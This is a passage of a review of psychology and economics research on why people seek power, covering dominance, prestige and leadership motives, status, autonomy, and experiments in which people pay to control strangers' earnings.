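To measure rank at work, the researchers asked 278 American and 550 British full-time employees eleven yes-or-no questions about their influence in their company, such as whether anyone reported to them. People with stronger leadership motives ranked higher in both countries, and neither dominance nor prestige motives predicted rank once the researchers took leadership motives into account.

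This may not show that people who want to lead end up leading, because the leadership scale includes the statements "I am often the leader" and "I make a good leader". A ward manager would have to agree with the first even if she disliked her job. She may also have come to enjoy leading only after her promotion. The correlation still suggests that people can get ahead at work without wanting to coerce others, since the employees with the strongest dominance motives ranked no higher than others with the same leadership score.

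### What separate scores can prove

Even if the three scales were perfectly separate, that would not show that people want to dominate for its own sake. Suppose a questionnaire asked people how much they wanted a bicycle and how much they wanted a bus pass. The answers would form two groups and predict different purchases, but most people want either one to get to work. Similarly, a desire to coerce others could be separate from a desire to be admired, and people could still want to coerce others as a means to something else.

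Of the dominance items, only "I enjoy bending others to my will" plainly describes someone who likes making people obey. A robber who wants only the money in the till could truthfully agree that he is willing to use aggressive tactics to get his way, and that he often tries to get his own way regardless of what others want. People who say they are willing to coerce others also tend to say they enjoy it, but we can't tell from a high total score which of the two mattered more to a particular person.

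The paper *Cheating at the Top* raises the possibility that dominant people mostly want what power brings. Its experiments linked dominance to cheating and found that dominant people pursued personal advantages even when they weren't competing with anyone. They might seek power because it frees them from constraints and lets them take a larger share of resources. Suessenbach and colleagues, by contrast, describe the dominance motive as functionally autonomous, meaning that people pursue dominance for its own sake, but none of their seven studies tested this by removing the other benefits of dominating.

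Their leadership scale may come closer to measuring an intrinsic desire for power. In a separate sample of 62 people, it correlated at 0.89 with an older scale that measures how much people want to lead simply because they enjoy it. It also includes statements about feeling confident when directing others' activities. So a nurse might want to run a ward simply because she enjoys deciding how the staff work, and still be appalled at the idea of frightening them. But she might also enjoy leading for the gratitude it brings, and a high score wouldn't rule that out.

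### Who wants to dominate

Li, Lynch and colleagues (2024), in *Power motives, personality correlates, and leadership outcomes*, sorted people into groups with similar patterns of scores on dominance, prestige and leadership motives. This can help show whether anyone wants to dominate without wanting to be admired, which correlations across a whole sample can't. They found the same three groups among 1,088 engineering students who worked in project teams and among 466 working adults. One group scored low on all three motives. Another had moderately strong prestige and leadership motives but a weak dominance motive. The last, which they call "ultra-dominance", had a prominent dominance motive along with strong prestige and leadership motives.

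Many people want to lead and be admired without wanting to dominate, but the analysis found no group that wanted only to dominate. People who want to dominate and don't care what anyone thinks of them seem to be rare, although this kind of analysis can miss a type that makes up only a small part of a sample. People in the ultra-dominance group were also more narcissistic and tended to see themselves as leaders, but their teammates did not find them any more leader-like than other people.

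This pattern has two possible explanations. People in the ultra-dominance group might want every kind of rank for its own sake, or they might want admiration above all and be willing to bully people who withhold it. *Dominance and Prestige Motivations to Lead in Adolescence* treats dominance and prestige as strategies that people may use to gain or keep rank, which would make bullying a means. Telling the two explanations apart would require giving these people plenty of admiration and seeing whether they stopped bullying.

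How distinct dominance is from leadership also depends on whom researchers ask. The correlation between the two was only 0.09 among the American employees, but 0.58 in *The role of dominance in sibling relationships*. In Cui (2026), *Social power motives, gendered traits, and aggression in eSports*, it was 0.78 among 295 Chinese players of *Honor of Kings*, a team-based mobile game. At 0.78, the two scales share about 60% of their variation and barely count as separate. Perhaps players see little difference between leading a team and ordering it around when a match is going badly. Cui also used adapted four-item scales, which may distinguish the motives less well.

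Cui reports that dominance consistently went with more aggression in the game, but the evidence from the first survey is mixed. The simple correlation between dominance and aggression was only 0.096, too small to distinguish from zero, and prestige correlated more strongly with aggression, at 0.165. The link with dominance is clearer in Cui's models that include the other motives, which in effect compare players who want to dominate with players who want to lead just as much but care less about dominating. Because the two motives are so closely related, few players differ much in this way, so the estimates depend on rather unusual people.

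### Is the desire for status fundamental?

The evidence for a desire to be admired is stronger. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, reviewed research from psychology, economics, public health and other fields. They use "status" as this report does, and argue that people grant it to someone who seems able and willing to help them. They define power as the ability to influence others by controlling resources or punishing them. In their view, people choose to defer to someone with status but have to defer to someone with power. Their example of power without status is a supervisor who got his job through nepotism and whose staff don't respect him.

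They propose four criteria for calling a motive fundamental. Satisfying it should improve people's long-term well-being and health, not just briefly lift their mood. The motive should lead to many kinds of behaviour in many settings. It should not derive from another motive, the way a desire for ice cream derives from hunger. And it should appear in people of different cultures, ages, sexes and personalities, though its strength can vary.

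In studies of friends, colleagues and neighbours, people with higher status in their group were happier. On average, a difference of one standard deviation in status went with a difference of 0.45 standard deviations in well-being. One study found that business students who gained status when they moved into their first jobs became happier, and those who lost status became less happy. Louis Tay and Ed Diener surveyed more than 60,000 people in 123 countries and found that respect predicted positive and negative feelings better than the satisfaction of any other need they measured. People are also more satisfied with their lives when they earn more than their neighbours, and unemployment hurts people more when those around them have jobs.

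Anderson and colleagues also conclude that people watch closely for changes in status, try to appear valuable to others, prefer groups that respect them and react strongly when their status is threatened. They find evidence of the desire for status in both sexes and across cultures, ages and personalities.

Anderson and colleagues' case is weakest on whether people want status for its own sake. They mainly consider the rival theory that people want respect in order to feel accepted. Several studies count against that theory, because status still predicted well-being when researchers controlled for how accepted people felt. In one experiment, volunteers who imagined meeting someone less respected than themselves reported greater well-being than those who imagined meeting someone more respected, while the two groups' sense of acceptance did not differ. But Anderson and colleagues also list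 influence over decisions and better access to scarce resources among the rewards of status, and controlling for acceptance doesn't test whether people want status for those rewards.

Anderson and colleagues also count studies of leadership and of rank in organisations as evidence about status. A senior manager with high morale has respect, but she also has a bigger salary and a lot of power. They acknowledge that rank brings power and advise caution about these studies. Tay and Diener asked people whether others treated them with respect and whether they felt proud of something, but a person can want decent treatment without wanting to rank above anyone.

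### Would dominance pass the same test?

Anderson and colleagues left studies of dominance out of their review, noting that few scholars, if any, have proposed a fundamental need to gain influence through fear. So the review doesn't show that dominance fails their criteria. But judging by the evidence above, dominance meets those criteria rather poorly.

Anderson and colleagues note that power does not strongly predict how happy people are. This doesn't directly test whether being able to intimidate others makes people happier, since a person can have power without frightening anyone. A better test would adapt the study of business students, following people as they gain or lose the ability to intimidate others and checking whether their happiness changes. People with strong dominance motives report more anger and verbal aggression, but the motive was only weakly linked to what they did with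 real money.

It is also doubtful that everyone wants to dominate. Among the 400 people who took Suessenbach and colleagues' questionnaire, the average answer to the dominance items fell between "disagree" and "slightly disagree". Men scored about half a standard deviation higher than women. Some people may not admit that they enjoy controlling others, so the true average could be higher. But Li and colleagues' results also suggest that the desire isn't universal, since only one of the three groups they sorted people into had a strong dominance motive.

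A motive can be intrinsic without being universal. Few people love collecting beetles, but those who do may want beetles for no further reason. If only one person in twenty wanted to dominate for its own sake, the desire would be too rare to count as a fundamental human motive, but there would still be enough of these people to fill many of the top positions in government and business.

It therefore matters more whether the desire to dominate comes from another desire. The desires for money and admiration are obvious candidates, and the desire not to be dominated is another. One of the questionnaire's six dominance items is "I try to control others rather than permit them to control me", and a nurse who dreads another bad boss could fully agree with it. Suessenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their scale combines wanting to dominate with not wanting to be dominated. *Cynical people desire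 power but rarely acquire it* (Stavrova, 2023) also found that cynical people score higher on dominance but not on prestige or leadership. A person who expects others to exploit her may want control over them mainly to protect herself.

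## Do people want to control others or to be free from control?

A nurse who takes over her ward can tell her colleagues what to do, and she is also free from her old boss, who can no longer change her shifts. Several psychologists think most people who seek power want that kind of freedom, and would lose interest in commanding others if they could get it another way.

### Power and choice

Van Dijke and Poppe (2006), in *Striving for personal power as a basis for social power dynamics*, disputed the common view that people have an intrinsic motive to gain power over others. They distinguished social power, which is power over others, from personal power, which is control over one's own outcomes, or autonomy in the sense used here. In their research, participants made investment decisions alongside a partner. According to a summary written at the time, *the pursuit of power* (2006), participants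 were keener to reduce their partner's power over them than to increase their own power over their partner. This was true however much the partner seemed to agree with their decisions, so they were not just protecting themselves from someone who disagreed with them about investing.

But this only shows which desire was stronger, and people may have had both. Someone who cared only about money might also have behaved this way, since a partner with power over your earnings can reduce them, while power over your partner's earnings won't necessarily increase yours.

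M. Ena Inesi and colleagues tested whether people want power more when they lack choice, and reported six experiments in *Power and Choice* (2011). The Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control* describes one in which people read about either a boss or an employee and imagined how they would feel in that role. They could then buy ice cream or glasses from a shop with three options or one with fifteen. Those who had imagined being the employee were willing to drive further or wait longer for the shop with fifteen. In other experiments, people whom the researchers had deprived of choice expressed a greater desire for a powerful position. People were content if they had power, choice or both, and were distinctly dissatisfied only if they had neither.

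This is a kind of substitution test, and people with choice did want power less. But the result is harder to interpret because the substitution also worked in the other direction. Imagining being a boss made people care less about having more flavours of ice cream, even though it didn't get them any more flavours. Similarly, someone who has just eaten an apple wants a pear less, but nobody eats pears to get apples. Inesi and her colleagues concluded roughly that power and choice might both give people a feeling of control that they enjoy. In that case people would enjoy commanding others, but something else could easily replace it. A boss also tends to have more freedom than an employee, so imagining the role brings to mind freedom as well as power over others.

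### What happens when people gain autonomy

In *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?*, Lammers, Stoker and colleagues (2016) asked whether people want a high position for influence over others, which is power in the sense used here, or for autonomy. They start from the idea that a high position can give a person either one, and that people in low positions can feel the lack of either. They ran nine studies in Europe, the United States and India.

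In the correlational studies, people who experienced power as autonomy wanted it more, while experiencing it as influence did not predict how much they wanted it. In other studies, the researchers changed how much autonomy or influence people felt they had. Gaining autonomy reduced the desire for power, but gaining influence did not. When people could choose to increase one or the other, they more often chose autonomy.

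In two of the experiments, 205 Americans and 181 Indians each recalled an occasion when they had controlled other people, lacked control over other people, been free of other people's control, or been under it. They then rated how much influence and autonomy they had at the time. Leach, Weick and Lammers (2017), in *Does influence beget autonomy?*, combined these ratings with those from similar experiments. People who recalled being free reported much more autonomy than people who recalled being under someone's control (2.10 standard deviations). People who recalled controlling others reported more influence than people who recalled lacking control (1.62 standard deviations). So the memories differed as the researchers intended, though people who recalled being free also reported somewhat more influence (0.44 standard deviations).

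As a substitution test, suppose the hospital lets the nurse set her own shifts but leaves her boss in charge of everyone else. If she then withdraws her application, she probably wanted the promotion for the freedom. Now suppose the hospital instead puts her in charge of three trainees while her boss keeps rewriting her shifts. If she wanted the promotion so she could command people, she should now want it less, because she already commands a few. Lammers and colleagues found that, on average, gaining autonomy reduced people's desire for power but gaining influence did not. This also makes the apple-and-pear explanation less plausible, because if influence and autonomy were just two sources of the same pleasant feeling, gaining either one should have reduced the desire for power.

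However, the finding about influence has another explanation. Russell thought that the love of power is insatiable and grows with experience. If so, influence over three trainees would not satisfy someone, and might only make her want influence over fourteen. The finding about autonomy is harder for him to explain, because someone who loves commanding people has no obvious reason to want to command them less when she can choose her own shifts.

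The two memory experiments also had no neutral condition, in which people recalled something unrelated to power. If people wanted power less after recalling freedom than after recalling being controlled, freedom may have reduced the desire, or being controlled may have increased it. The difference matters for someone who is neither oppressed nor unusually free, because if only being controlled has an effect, she might want power for some other reason.

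The way the researchers measured autonomy is also a problem. *Exploring Negative Beliefs About Power* adapted its questions from Lammers and colleagues. The autonomy questions are about whether people "are able to do whatever they want to do" and can follow their own wishes. Someone who wants to order servants about could say yes to both, and his enjoyment of power over others would then count as autonomy. The influence questions are about whether people are responsible for others, which many would find a burden. So if the autonomy score predicts who wants power and the influence score doesn't, that may be partly because of how the questions separate autonomy from influence.

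### Does controlling others make people free?

People who seek power in order to be free may be mistaken about what it brings. Leach and colleagues expected people with influence over others to have more autonomy too. They asked 298 students to spend seven minutes describing either an occasion of one of the four kinds above or their last grocery trip. They combined the results with earlier data from 498 people.

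People who recalled having control over others felt hardly more autonomous than people who recalled lacking it, with a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. They felt about as autonomous as people who described buying groceries. But people who recalled being under someone else's control reported as little influence as people who recalled having no control over others. So people who lacked autonomy also felt they had little influence, but having influence did not go with feeling especially autonomous.

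A survey of 266 other students gave similar results. Students who generally felt influential also tended to feel in control of their lives, but the correlation was only 0.21. The link was mostly stronger among students who felt they had little influence or little control.

Leach and colleagues suggest that influence brings responsibility and scrutiny, which take away the freedom it might have provided. A ward manager has to answer for fourteen nurses' mistakes, justify her budget, and come in when two nurses are ill. Leach and colleagues also point out that people with nobody above them in their organisation might escape this, and the last study by Lammers and colleagues gives some support for that. If so, a moderately ambitious person might find each promotion disappointing and conclude that she needs another one.

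People expect the powerful to be free. In *Exploring Negative Beliefs About Power*, 397 Americans recruited online imagined either people with power or people without it, and rated their autonomy on a seven-point scale. The powerful averaged 5.77 and the powerless 2.76, a difference of 2.29 standard deviations. When people recalled their own experience of influence, the difference was only 0.15 standard deviations. These figures aren't directly comparable, since someone imagining "the powerful" may think of a president or a billionaire, while a student recalling control over others may think of babysitting. Leach and colleagues make a similar point, that tyrants and rich bankers come to mind more easily than bosses with heavy responsibilities.

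The nurse may still be right about her own case. People who recalled controlling others felt far more autonomous than people who recalled being controlled, by 1.41 standard deviations. So taking charge might restore ordinary freedom to someone with a terrible boss, even if it wouldn't make an already free person any freer. But she could also get away from her boss without taking charge of anyone, for example by changing hospitals or working for herself.

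People who are mistaken about what power brings can still want it only as a means, just as someone who takes a useless medicine wants to get well. Their motive can be tested when they discover the mistake. If people want power only for the freedom, those who find that it leaves them with less should want to give it up. A manager who finds that she has less time and more supervision than before, and still fights to keep the job, must want something else from it, though that might be the salary rather than the power itself.

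### Power as protection

Some people may want power to be safe rather than free. Security means protection from harm or exploitation by others, and a person can have either security or autonomy without the other. A civil servant who is hard to sack may have to follow rules all day, while a freelance translator can work when she likes and still lose a month's income to a client who refuses to pay. Hobbes's argument was mainly about security, since his moderate man fears losing what he has.

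Stavrova and her colleagues studied this desire in cynical people, who believe that others act only out of self-interest. They surveyed 688 Dutch students and 397 working adults about their fear of exploitation ("I tend to worry that other people will take advantage of me") and their willingness to exploit others ("I wouldn't mind using other people to get what I want"). Cynicism was more strongly correlated with the fear than with the willingness, and they conclude that cynical people want power more to avoid exploitation than to exploit. But the correlations between these attitudes and the desire for power itself suggest something different.

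| Correlation with | Fear of exploitation | Willingness to exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Cynicism, students | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Cynicism, workers | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| General desire for power, students | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| General desire for power, workers | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Dominance motive, workers | 0.31 | 0.74 |

Among the students, the desire for power was more closely related to willingness to exploit others, which accounts for about 15% of its variation, than to fear of being exploited, which accounts for about 4%. The researchers did not ask people what they wanted power *for*, and they inferred their conclusion about cynical people from the attitudes that tend to go with cynicism. The link between cynicism and the general desire for power was modest among the students (0.24) and close to zero among the workers (0.08).

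The figure of 0.74 is weaker evidence that people with a dominance motive are predators than it looks, because the questions overlap. Someone who says she is willing to use aggressive tactics to get her way will probably also say that she wouldn't mind using people. And people can use others without enjoying control over them, as the example of the armed robber shows. So the results count against security as the main reason people want power, but they don't show that people want it for its own sake.

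Security may still matter a good deal to cynical people, who tend to have stronger dominance motives. Stavrova and her colleagues suggest that some of them dominate others to avoid being taken advantage of first. A nurse who thinks her colleagues will cheat her if she lets them might therefore bully them without enjoying it. A few years of fair treatment could end her bullying, but would be unlikely to change a nurse who likes frightening people.

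Cynical people are also less likely to become leaders. In one study, students worked online in groups of six for half an hour and then nominated a leader, and the more cynical students were chosen less often. Another study followed about 9,000 German employees for up to ten years and found that the more cynical ones were less likely to become leaders. Other people may not want to follow someone who distrusts them, but cynical people may also not apply, because they don't especially want to lead. Either way, people who want control out of fear may be rarer among bosses than among people who wish they were in control, so we can't learn how common that motive is by studying bosses.

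Fear of losing power might also make bosses hold on to it. A survey of 700 readers of a Dutch management magazine found that the less power leaders had, the less willing they were to share it, according to the University of Groningen's *Self-governing often fails as managers are afraid of losing power* (2017). Hobbes would have expected this of people who feel insecure. But a manager with little power also has less to spare, so she would be less willing to share it whether she wanted it for safety or enjoyed having it.

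### Power and basic needs

Power can bring more than freedom and safety. Pratto, Lee and colleagues (2011) argue that struggles over power occur in every society because people use power to meet their basic needs. On their account, people act when they notice or expect an unmet need, as a hungry person looks for food. People can also turn one kind of power into another. For example, a landlord can use his wealth to gain political influence, then use that influence to protect his wealth.

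This would explain why a desire for power can survive a substitution test even in someone who wants power only as a means. The nurse who can choose her own shifts may still want power because she needs money for her mother's care. A desire that fades is more informative because it suggests that autonomy was at least part of the goal.

Pratto and colleagues, like Hobbes, understand power broadly. If it includes any means of meeting a need, then people want power as a means almost by definition. That doesn't show that they want to give orders only as a means. The comparison with hunger doesn't show this either, since people might want to command others without thinking of any need, just as the child wants the mango without thinking of the energy in it.

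### Flattering answers, weak methods and unusual people

Many of these studies asked people about their own desires, and wanting to be free sounds better than wanting to control others. People who enjoy controlling others may therefore have hidden it, or may sincerely have believed that they only wanted to be free. But autonomy may not be as flattering as it seems. *Exploring Negative Beliefs About Power* found that people expect someone with a lot of autonomy to behave less morally, as they do someone with a lot of influence. A desire to look good is also harder to reconcile with the experiments in which gaining autonomy made people want power less, because participants would have had to guess what the researchers were comparing and adjust their answers to fit.

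Relying on imagined roles and recalled episodes is a more serious weakness. Wanting a powerful position for a few minutes after remembering a bad boss is very different from spending twenty years getting one. *Effects of Participant Displeasure on the Social-Psychological Study of Power* (Rinderknecht, 2019) reports that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, widely dislike being asked to recall experiences of power. Lammers and colleagues recruited the participants in their two memory experiments there. People who dislike a task may rush it. Careless answers usually hide effects rather than create them, so they are more of a problem for the finding that influence makes no difference than for the finding that autonomy does.

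An average can also hide a minority who want control over others. Suppose that 90 people in a group of 100 want power to be free, and the other ten want it because they enjoy commanding people. When all 100 gain autonomy, the 90 might rate their desire for power at 4 out of 7 instead of 5, while the ten stay at 6. The group's average would fall from 5.1 to 4.2. Someone who saw only the average could conclude that people want power for the sake of autonomy, which is true of most of the group but not of the ten whom Russell would expect to be the most likely to win high office.

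Researchers could look for such people by repeating the experiments with participants who score high on the dominance motive and checking whether autonomy satisfies them too. They could also test who still wants power over others when it doesn't bring autonomy, as Pikulina and Tergiman did in an experiment with real money.

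## Will people pay for power that brings them nothing else?

Suppose a nurse would give up some of her wages to set the bonuses on another ward, in secret and with no other benefit to herself. She must want something other than money, admiration or freedom from her boss. Economists have offered people similar choices in experiments with small sums of real money. The first experiments could not separate the desire for power from the desire for autonomy, and economists designed later ones to do so.

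### The right to decide

A decision right is the authority to make a particular choice, such as which project a team will pursue. Economists traditionally assumed that people value decision rights only for the outcomes they can get by using them. In an experiment by Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), a principal could keep a decision right or delegate it to an agent. Principals often kept it even when they could expect to do much better by delegating, as Neri and Rommeswinkel recount in *Decision Rights* (2014).

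Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) then found that people value such a right beyond what it earns them. They argued that attitudes to risk, concern for the other player and an illusion of control could not explain this. Principals valued the right more when more money was at stake and when their interests were closer to the agent's. The second result is surprising if principals wanted to impose their will, because they would have less reason to overrule an agent whose interests were close to their own. But the researchers acknowledged that they could not tell whether principals wanted "to be able to affect someone else's payoffs" or disliked having someone else affect theirs.

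Neri and Rommeswinkel tried to separate these motives by selling a decision right and varying what came with it. In their game, one of two players picks a card that determines what both earn. Each player sees which card pays him more, but not which card pays the other more. Player 1 bids up to 100 points for the right to pick, and a computer then draws a number from 1 to 100. If his bid is at least as high as the number, he pays the number and picks the card. Otherwise Player 2 picks. Because Player 1 pays the number, not his bid, he does best to bid what the right is worth to him.

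In some rounds, the better card paid Player 1 75 points and the worse card paid him 25. He would get 75 points if he picked for himself, but an average of 50 if he left the decision to Player 2, who wouldn't know which card was which. Someone who cared only about his average earnings would therefore bid 25. Someone who disliked risk would bid more, so the researchers measured attitudes to risk in a separate game and adjusted for them. Players still valued the right itself at about 20% of the difference between the best and worst outcomes, or another 10 points in these rounds.

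To find out why, the researchers changed what happened to Player 2. In one round, he received 70 points whichever card Player 1 picked, and in another he received 75 or 25 depending on the card. The right to pick was worth the same amount of money to Player 1 in both rounds, but it gave him power over Player 2 only in the second. In a further treatment, winning gave Player 1 a single card, so its only effect was to stop Player 2 from choosing for him.

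Interference here means having your outcome depend on what someone else wants. A dislike of it best explained the behaviour of 56% to 77% of players, depending on the analysis, and there was only weak evidence that players wanted power. These results agree with what Lammers and colleagues found about autonomy, and have the advantage of coming from decisions about real money.

However, the game gave players a rather limited power. Player 1 could not see which card Player 2 preferred, so deciding whether Player 2 got 75 or 25 was much like tossing a coin. The researchers hid this information to stop players from acting out of kindness or spite, but this also prevented players who enjoy rewarding and punishing people from doing either on purpose. The result shows that people dislike interference more than they enjoy affecting a stranger blindly, though they might still enjoy affecting him deliberately.

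### The Power Game

A better test would let a player decide exactly what happens to someone else, with nobody able to interfere. *Preferences for Power* (Pikulina and Tergiman, 2017; final version 2020) introduced a game that does this. The players were 288 undergraduates at Pennsylvania State University.

The game pairs two strangers, A and B, and only A makes decisions. If A does nothing, both receive $12.30. She can instead pay to set B's earnings at any amount from nothing to $16.30. The price varies by round, from 25 cents to $2. In one additional round setting B's earnings is free, and in another A receives 25 cents for doing it.

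Suppose A pays $1 and gives B $7, which leaves A with $11.30. This doesn't show that she wants power, because she may just prefer strangers to earn less than she does. Similarly, another player who pays $1 to give B $16.30 may just be generous. Both would then have social preferences, meaning they care how much other people receive, whoever decides.

The second part of the game distinguishes social preferences from a desire for power. A now chooses between two fixed outcomes: the one she paid for earlier, with $11.30 for her and $7 for B, or $12.30 each. If she paid because she wanted B to have $7, she should give up the dollar again rather than turn down the allocation she bought. The money is the same both times, but in the first part giving up the dollar let her choose from a whole range of amounts, while in the second it gets her only one.

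About 64% of players paid at least once to set B's earnings. When it was free, 81% did so. But only 42% of the players who paid $1 in the first part gave up $1 for the same allocation in the second.

Pikulina and Tergiman then classified the 178 players who had been fully consistent, meaning they paid up to a certain price and never above it. About 28% paid in the first part and never in the second, so they valued power and had no social preferences. About 47% never gave up money in either part, which economists call having standard preferences. Another 19% had social preferences, some of them combined with a liking or dislike of power. Pikulina and Tergiman report that 36% had preferences for power in any capacity, but this includes about 4% who disliked it, so about 32% liked it. Leaving out the inconsistent players made little difference, since 25% of all 288 players valued only power.

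Some players may have wanted power too weakly for the game to detect, because someone who would pay only 10 cents for it appears not to want it at all. Players who valued only power were willing to pay $1.08 for it on average, nearly 9% of what they would otherwise have received.

These players seemed to care little what B got, rather like Russell's politician, who will adopt any programme that gets him into office. Players with social preferences nearly all gave B the full $16.30 every time. Players who valued only power gave him an average of $9.91, less than he would have received if they had left him alone, and they varied the amount a good deal. When the researchers had everyone play the first part again, about four in five of these players paid for power again, but only about a third of those gave the same amounts as before.

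Another possible explanation is that a player who gives B $10 feels kind because she could have given him nothing, and loses that feeling when the only alternative is $12.30 each. But such a player should always give the maximum, since it costs her no more once she has paid, or at least stand by her generous allocations in the second part. Players who valued only power did neither, and withdrew their generous allocations along with their mean ones. They also had little reason to show off to B, because the experiment began with lotteries, and any money he received might have come from one of those.

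Confusion doesn't explain the result either, since 8% of the players who valued only power said they had found something confusing, compared with 13% of players with standard preferences. Boredom is a more serious possibility, because setting a stranger's pay is more entertaining than not setting it. Players who declined had to type a few characters of their choice, so that everyone had something to do, but that isn't very entertaining. In an earlier version with 292 people, players who declined set their own earnings instead, and a substantial share still paid to set B's. But choosing between $12.30 and a smaller amount for oneself takes no thought, so this may not have been much of a distraction.

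### A person, a charity and a computer

Pikulina and Tergiman ran three more versions of the game to find out what the players were enjoying. In the first, they lowered the maximum A could give from $16.30 to $12.30. In the second, A set how much a charity received. In the third, if A paid, a computer picked B's earnings at random.

| Version | Consistent players | Share who valued power only | Average price they would pay |
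|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 178 | 27.5% | $1.08 |
| Maximum of $12.30 | 48 | 20.8% | $0.60 |
| Charity | 50 | 4.0% | $0.25 |
| Computer | 47 | 2.1% | $0.75 |

Among the consistent players, only two valued power alone in the charity version and only one in the computer version. So most of the players who valued power only in the original game probably weren't paying just to have more options or to type in a number, since the charity version offered both. They weren't paying to make a stranger's earnings unpredictable either. They apparently cared that they made the decision and that it was about a person. The computer result may also explain why Neri and Rommeswinkel found so little desire for power, since their players affected each other without knowing what they were doing.

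The charity version may be less decisive than it looks. Someone with no opinion about what a stranger should earn may still think a charity should get as much as possible. She would then pay for the same allocation in both parts of the game, and the researchers would count her as having social preferences. Even if she also enjoyed controlling the charity's money, her behaviour wouldn't show it. A neutral recipient, such as the university's general budget, would have avoided this problem.

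In the version with a maximum of $12.30, B receives $12.30 if A doesn't pay, so A can only use the power she buys to take money away from him. Ten of the 48 consistent players still paid for it, then refused to pay for the same allocations in the second part. So some people valued power over a stranger even when they couldn't use it to help him. Their share is not statistically different from the share in the original game, though they were willing to pay less.

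Gomez-Martinez and Herz point out that A always has some power over B, because her choice determines what he gets even if she declines to pay. The Power Game therefore shows that some people want more power over a stranger than they already have, but not that they would pay for power if they had none.

### Choosing between two equally good outcomes

Gomez-Martinez and Herz designed a much larger experiment to fill this gap. In June 2023, they recruited 1,800 participants online, 300 each from the United States, Britain, Germany, Poland, Portugal and Mexico.

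In the first step, a participant makes ten choices between two ways of giving points to two strangers. One option always gives both strangers 2,000 points. The other gives the first stranger 3,000 and the second an amount that changes from one choice to the next. The participant gets 2,000 points either way. Suppose she picks the equal option whenever the unequal one would give the second stranger less than 1,400 points, and the unequal option whenever it would give him more. She then values the two options equally when the unequal one would give him exactly 1,400.

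In the second step, two new strangers will receive one of those two equally good allocations. The participant can choose which one herself or let another participant, the delegate, choose. Choosing herself sometimes costs her points and sometimes earns her a bonus, up to 500 points either way. If she cares only about what the strangers get, she should pay nothing to choose, because she thinks both allocations are equally good. Her own earnings don't depend on what the delegate picks, so she isn't paying for autonomy, and nobody is watching, so she isn't paying for admiration. If she pays 100 points to choose, the most obvious reason is that she wants to be the one who chooses.

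Among the 1,514 people for whom the researchers could identify two equally good options, 41.4% would pay to choose, 39.8% would pay nothing and 18.8% would pay to avoid choosing. Those who would pay to choose would give up an average of 8.2% of their 2,000 points, and those who would pay to avoid it would give up 4.7%. The average across all 1,514 was 2.5%, counting payments to avoid choosing as negative. The researchers could not identify two equally good options for another 286 people, some of whom always gave the same answer.

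Almost a fifth of people disliked having power in this experiment, but hardly anyone did in the Power Game. The size of the prices may explain the difference. People who disliked choosing would give up about 94 points (roughly 8p) to avoid it. The smallest sum a player could give up in the Power Game was 25 cents, so the game would have missed most mild dislikes. Letting a delegate decide may also be more attractive than leaving a default in place, because someone else then takes the responsibility.

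The method depends on finding two options that the participant values equally. If the first step gets this wrong, she may pay to stop the delegate from picking the worse option, which has nothing to do with wanting power. But for people like the 1,005 who made no inconsistent choices in the first step, the method can locate the point of indifference to within about 10 points. Those 1,005 would pay 43.9 points on average, not much lower than the 49.9 points for the whole sample, and about 45% of them would pay nothing. Few people are likely to give up 100 of their own points to protect a stranger from losing 10.

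Random errors in the second step can't explain the result either, because 627 people would pay to choose and only 285 would pay to avoid choosing. If people's true price were always zero and they just answered carelessly, we would expect those numbers to be about equal.

A harder objection is that someone can be torn between two options and still care about the choice. A participant deciding whether one stranger should lose 600 points so that another can gain 1,000 may care a great deal, and may want to think it over again rather than leave it to somebody who might not think at all. She would be paying to make sure that someone takes the decision seriously. We might expect this most from conscientious people. Conscientiousness did not significantly predict what people would pay, but the questionnaire measured it only briefly. The experiment also had no version with a charity, so it can't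 show how much people would pay to make a similar choice that gave them no power over a person.

### Who pays

Gomez-Martinez and Herz also asked participants about their politics and personalities. People who would pay to choose had a better opinion of rule by the army and of government by a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections, and a somewhat worse opinion of democracy. They were also more conservative on social and economic questions. Their opinion of government by experts was no different from other participants', so they didn't favour every undemocratic form of government.

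People with a stronger desire to choose scored higher on social dominance orientation, a questionnaire measure of how much someone favours social hierarchy and the dominance of some groups over others. They had also put less weight on equality in the first step of the experiment. On average, people who cared only about the total number of points would pay more to choose than people who insisted that the poorer stranger be no worse off.

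These links mostly held when the researchers controlled for age, income, education and personality, but they are weak. The coefficients for authoritarian attitudes and social dominance orientation ranged from about 0.04 to 0.12, so we couldn't guess a person's politics from what they paid. Social dominance orientation is also an attitude to groups, and someone can think the upper classes should rule without wanting to give orders herself.

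If the experiment measures a desire for power, people who pay more should also score higher on an older questionnaire about power motives. They did, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for personality and background. The researchers reply that the questionnaire mixes the desire for power itself with the desire for things it brings, such as status. This is plausible, since Suessenbach and colleagues raised much the same problem with older scales. But it means that nobody has confirmed the new measure against an independent one. People who paid more also scored higher on another questionnaire, which measures the desire for control over events in general. This could mean that people who like being in control of their own lives also like deciding things for strangers, even when the decision doesn't affect them.

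### Paying for worthless points

Players in the Power Game buy the whole range of amounts as a package, so we can't tell how much of that range they wanted. In *The Allures of Power*, Gidseg (2025) let players at the University of Arizona choose how much power to buy. Both players again start with $12.30, and one of them can spend up to $2 to change the other's earnings. How far she can change them depends on how much she spends and on the terms of the round.

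In one round, for example, every dollar she spends lets her raise or lower her partner's earnings by up to $2. If she spends 50 cents, she can set them anywhere from $11.30 to $13.30. If she then raises them by 40 cents, she has wasted 30 cents on power she didn't use, because 20 cents would have been enough. She learns nothing between buying the power and using it, so if she cared only about what her partner received, she would have bought exactly as much as she needed. Gidseg found that players often bought more than they needed.

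Gidseg also had the same people play for worthless points. The rules were the same, except that a player now spent money to be able to change her partner's points. These points appeared on his screen next to his earnings but did not affect them. A generous or spiteful player had no reason to spend money on this, but many players bought as much power over points as over money.

In a third game, copied from Pikulina and Tergiman, players chose between fixed outcomes. They again turned down allocations they had earlier paid for and took $12.30 each.

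Gidseg sorted players into four types by what they did with their partners' money:

| Type | Behaviour | Share of players |
|---|---|---|
| Capricious | Raised the partner's earnings at least once and lowered them at least once | 37% |
| Benevolent | Raised them and never lowered them | 28% |
| Selfish | Bought power once or never | 24% |
| Malevolent | Lowered them and never raised them | 10% |

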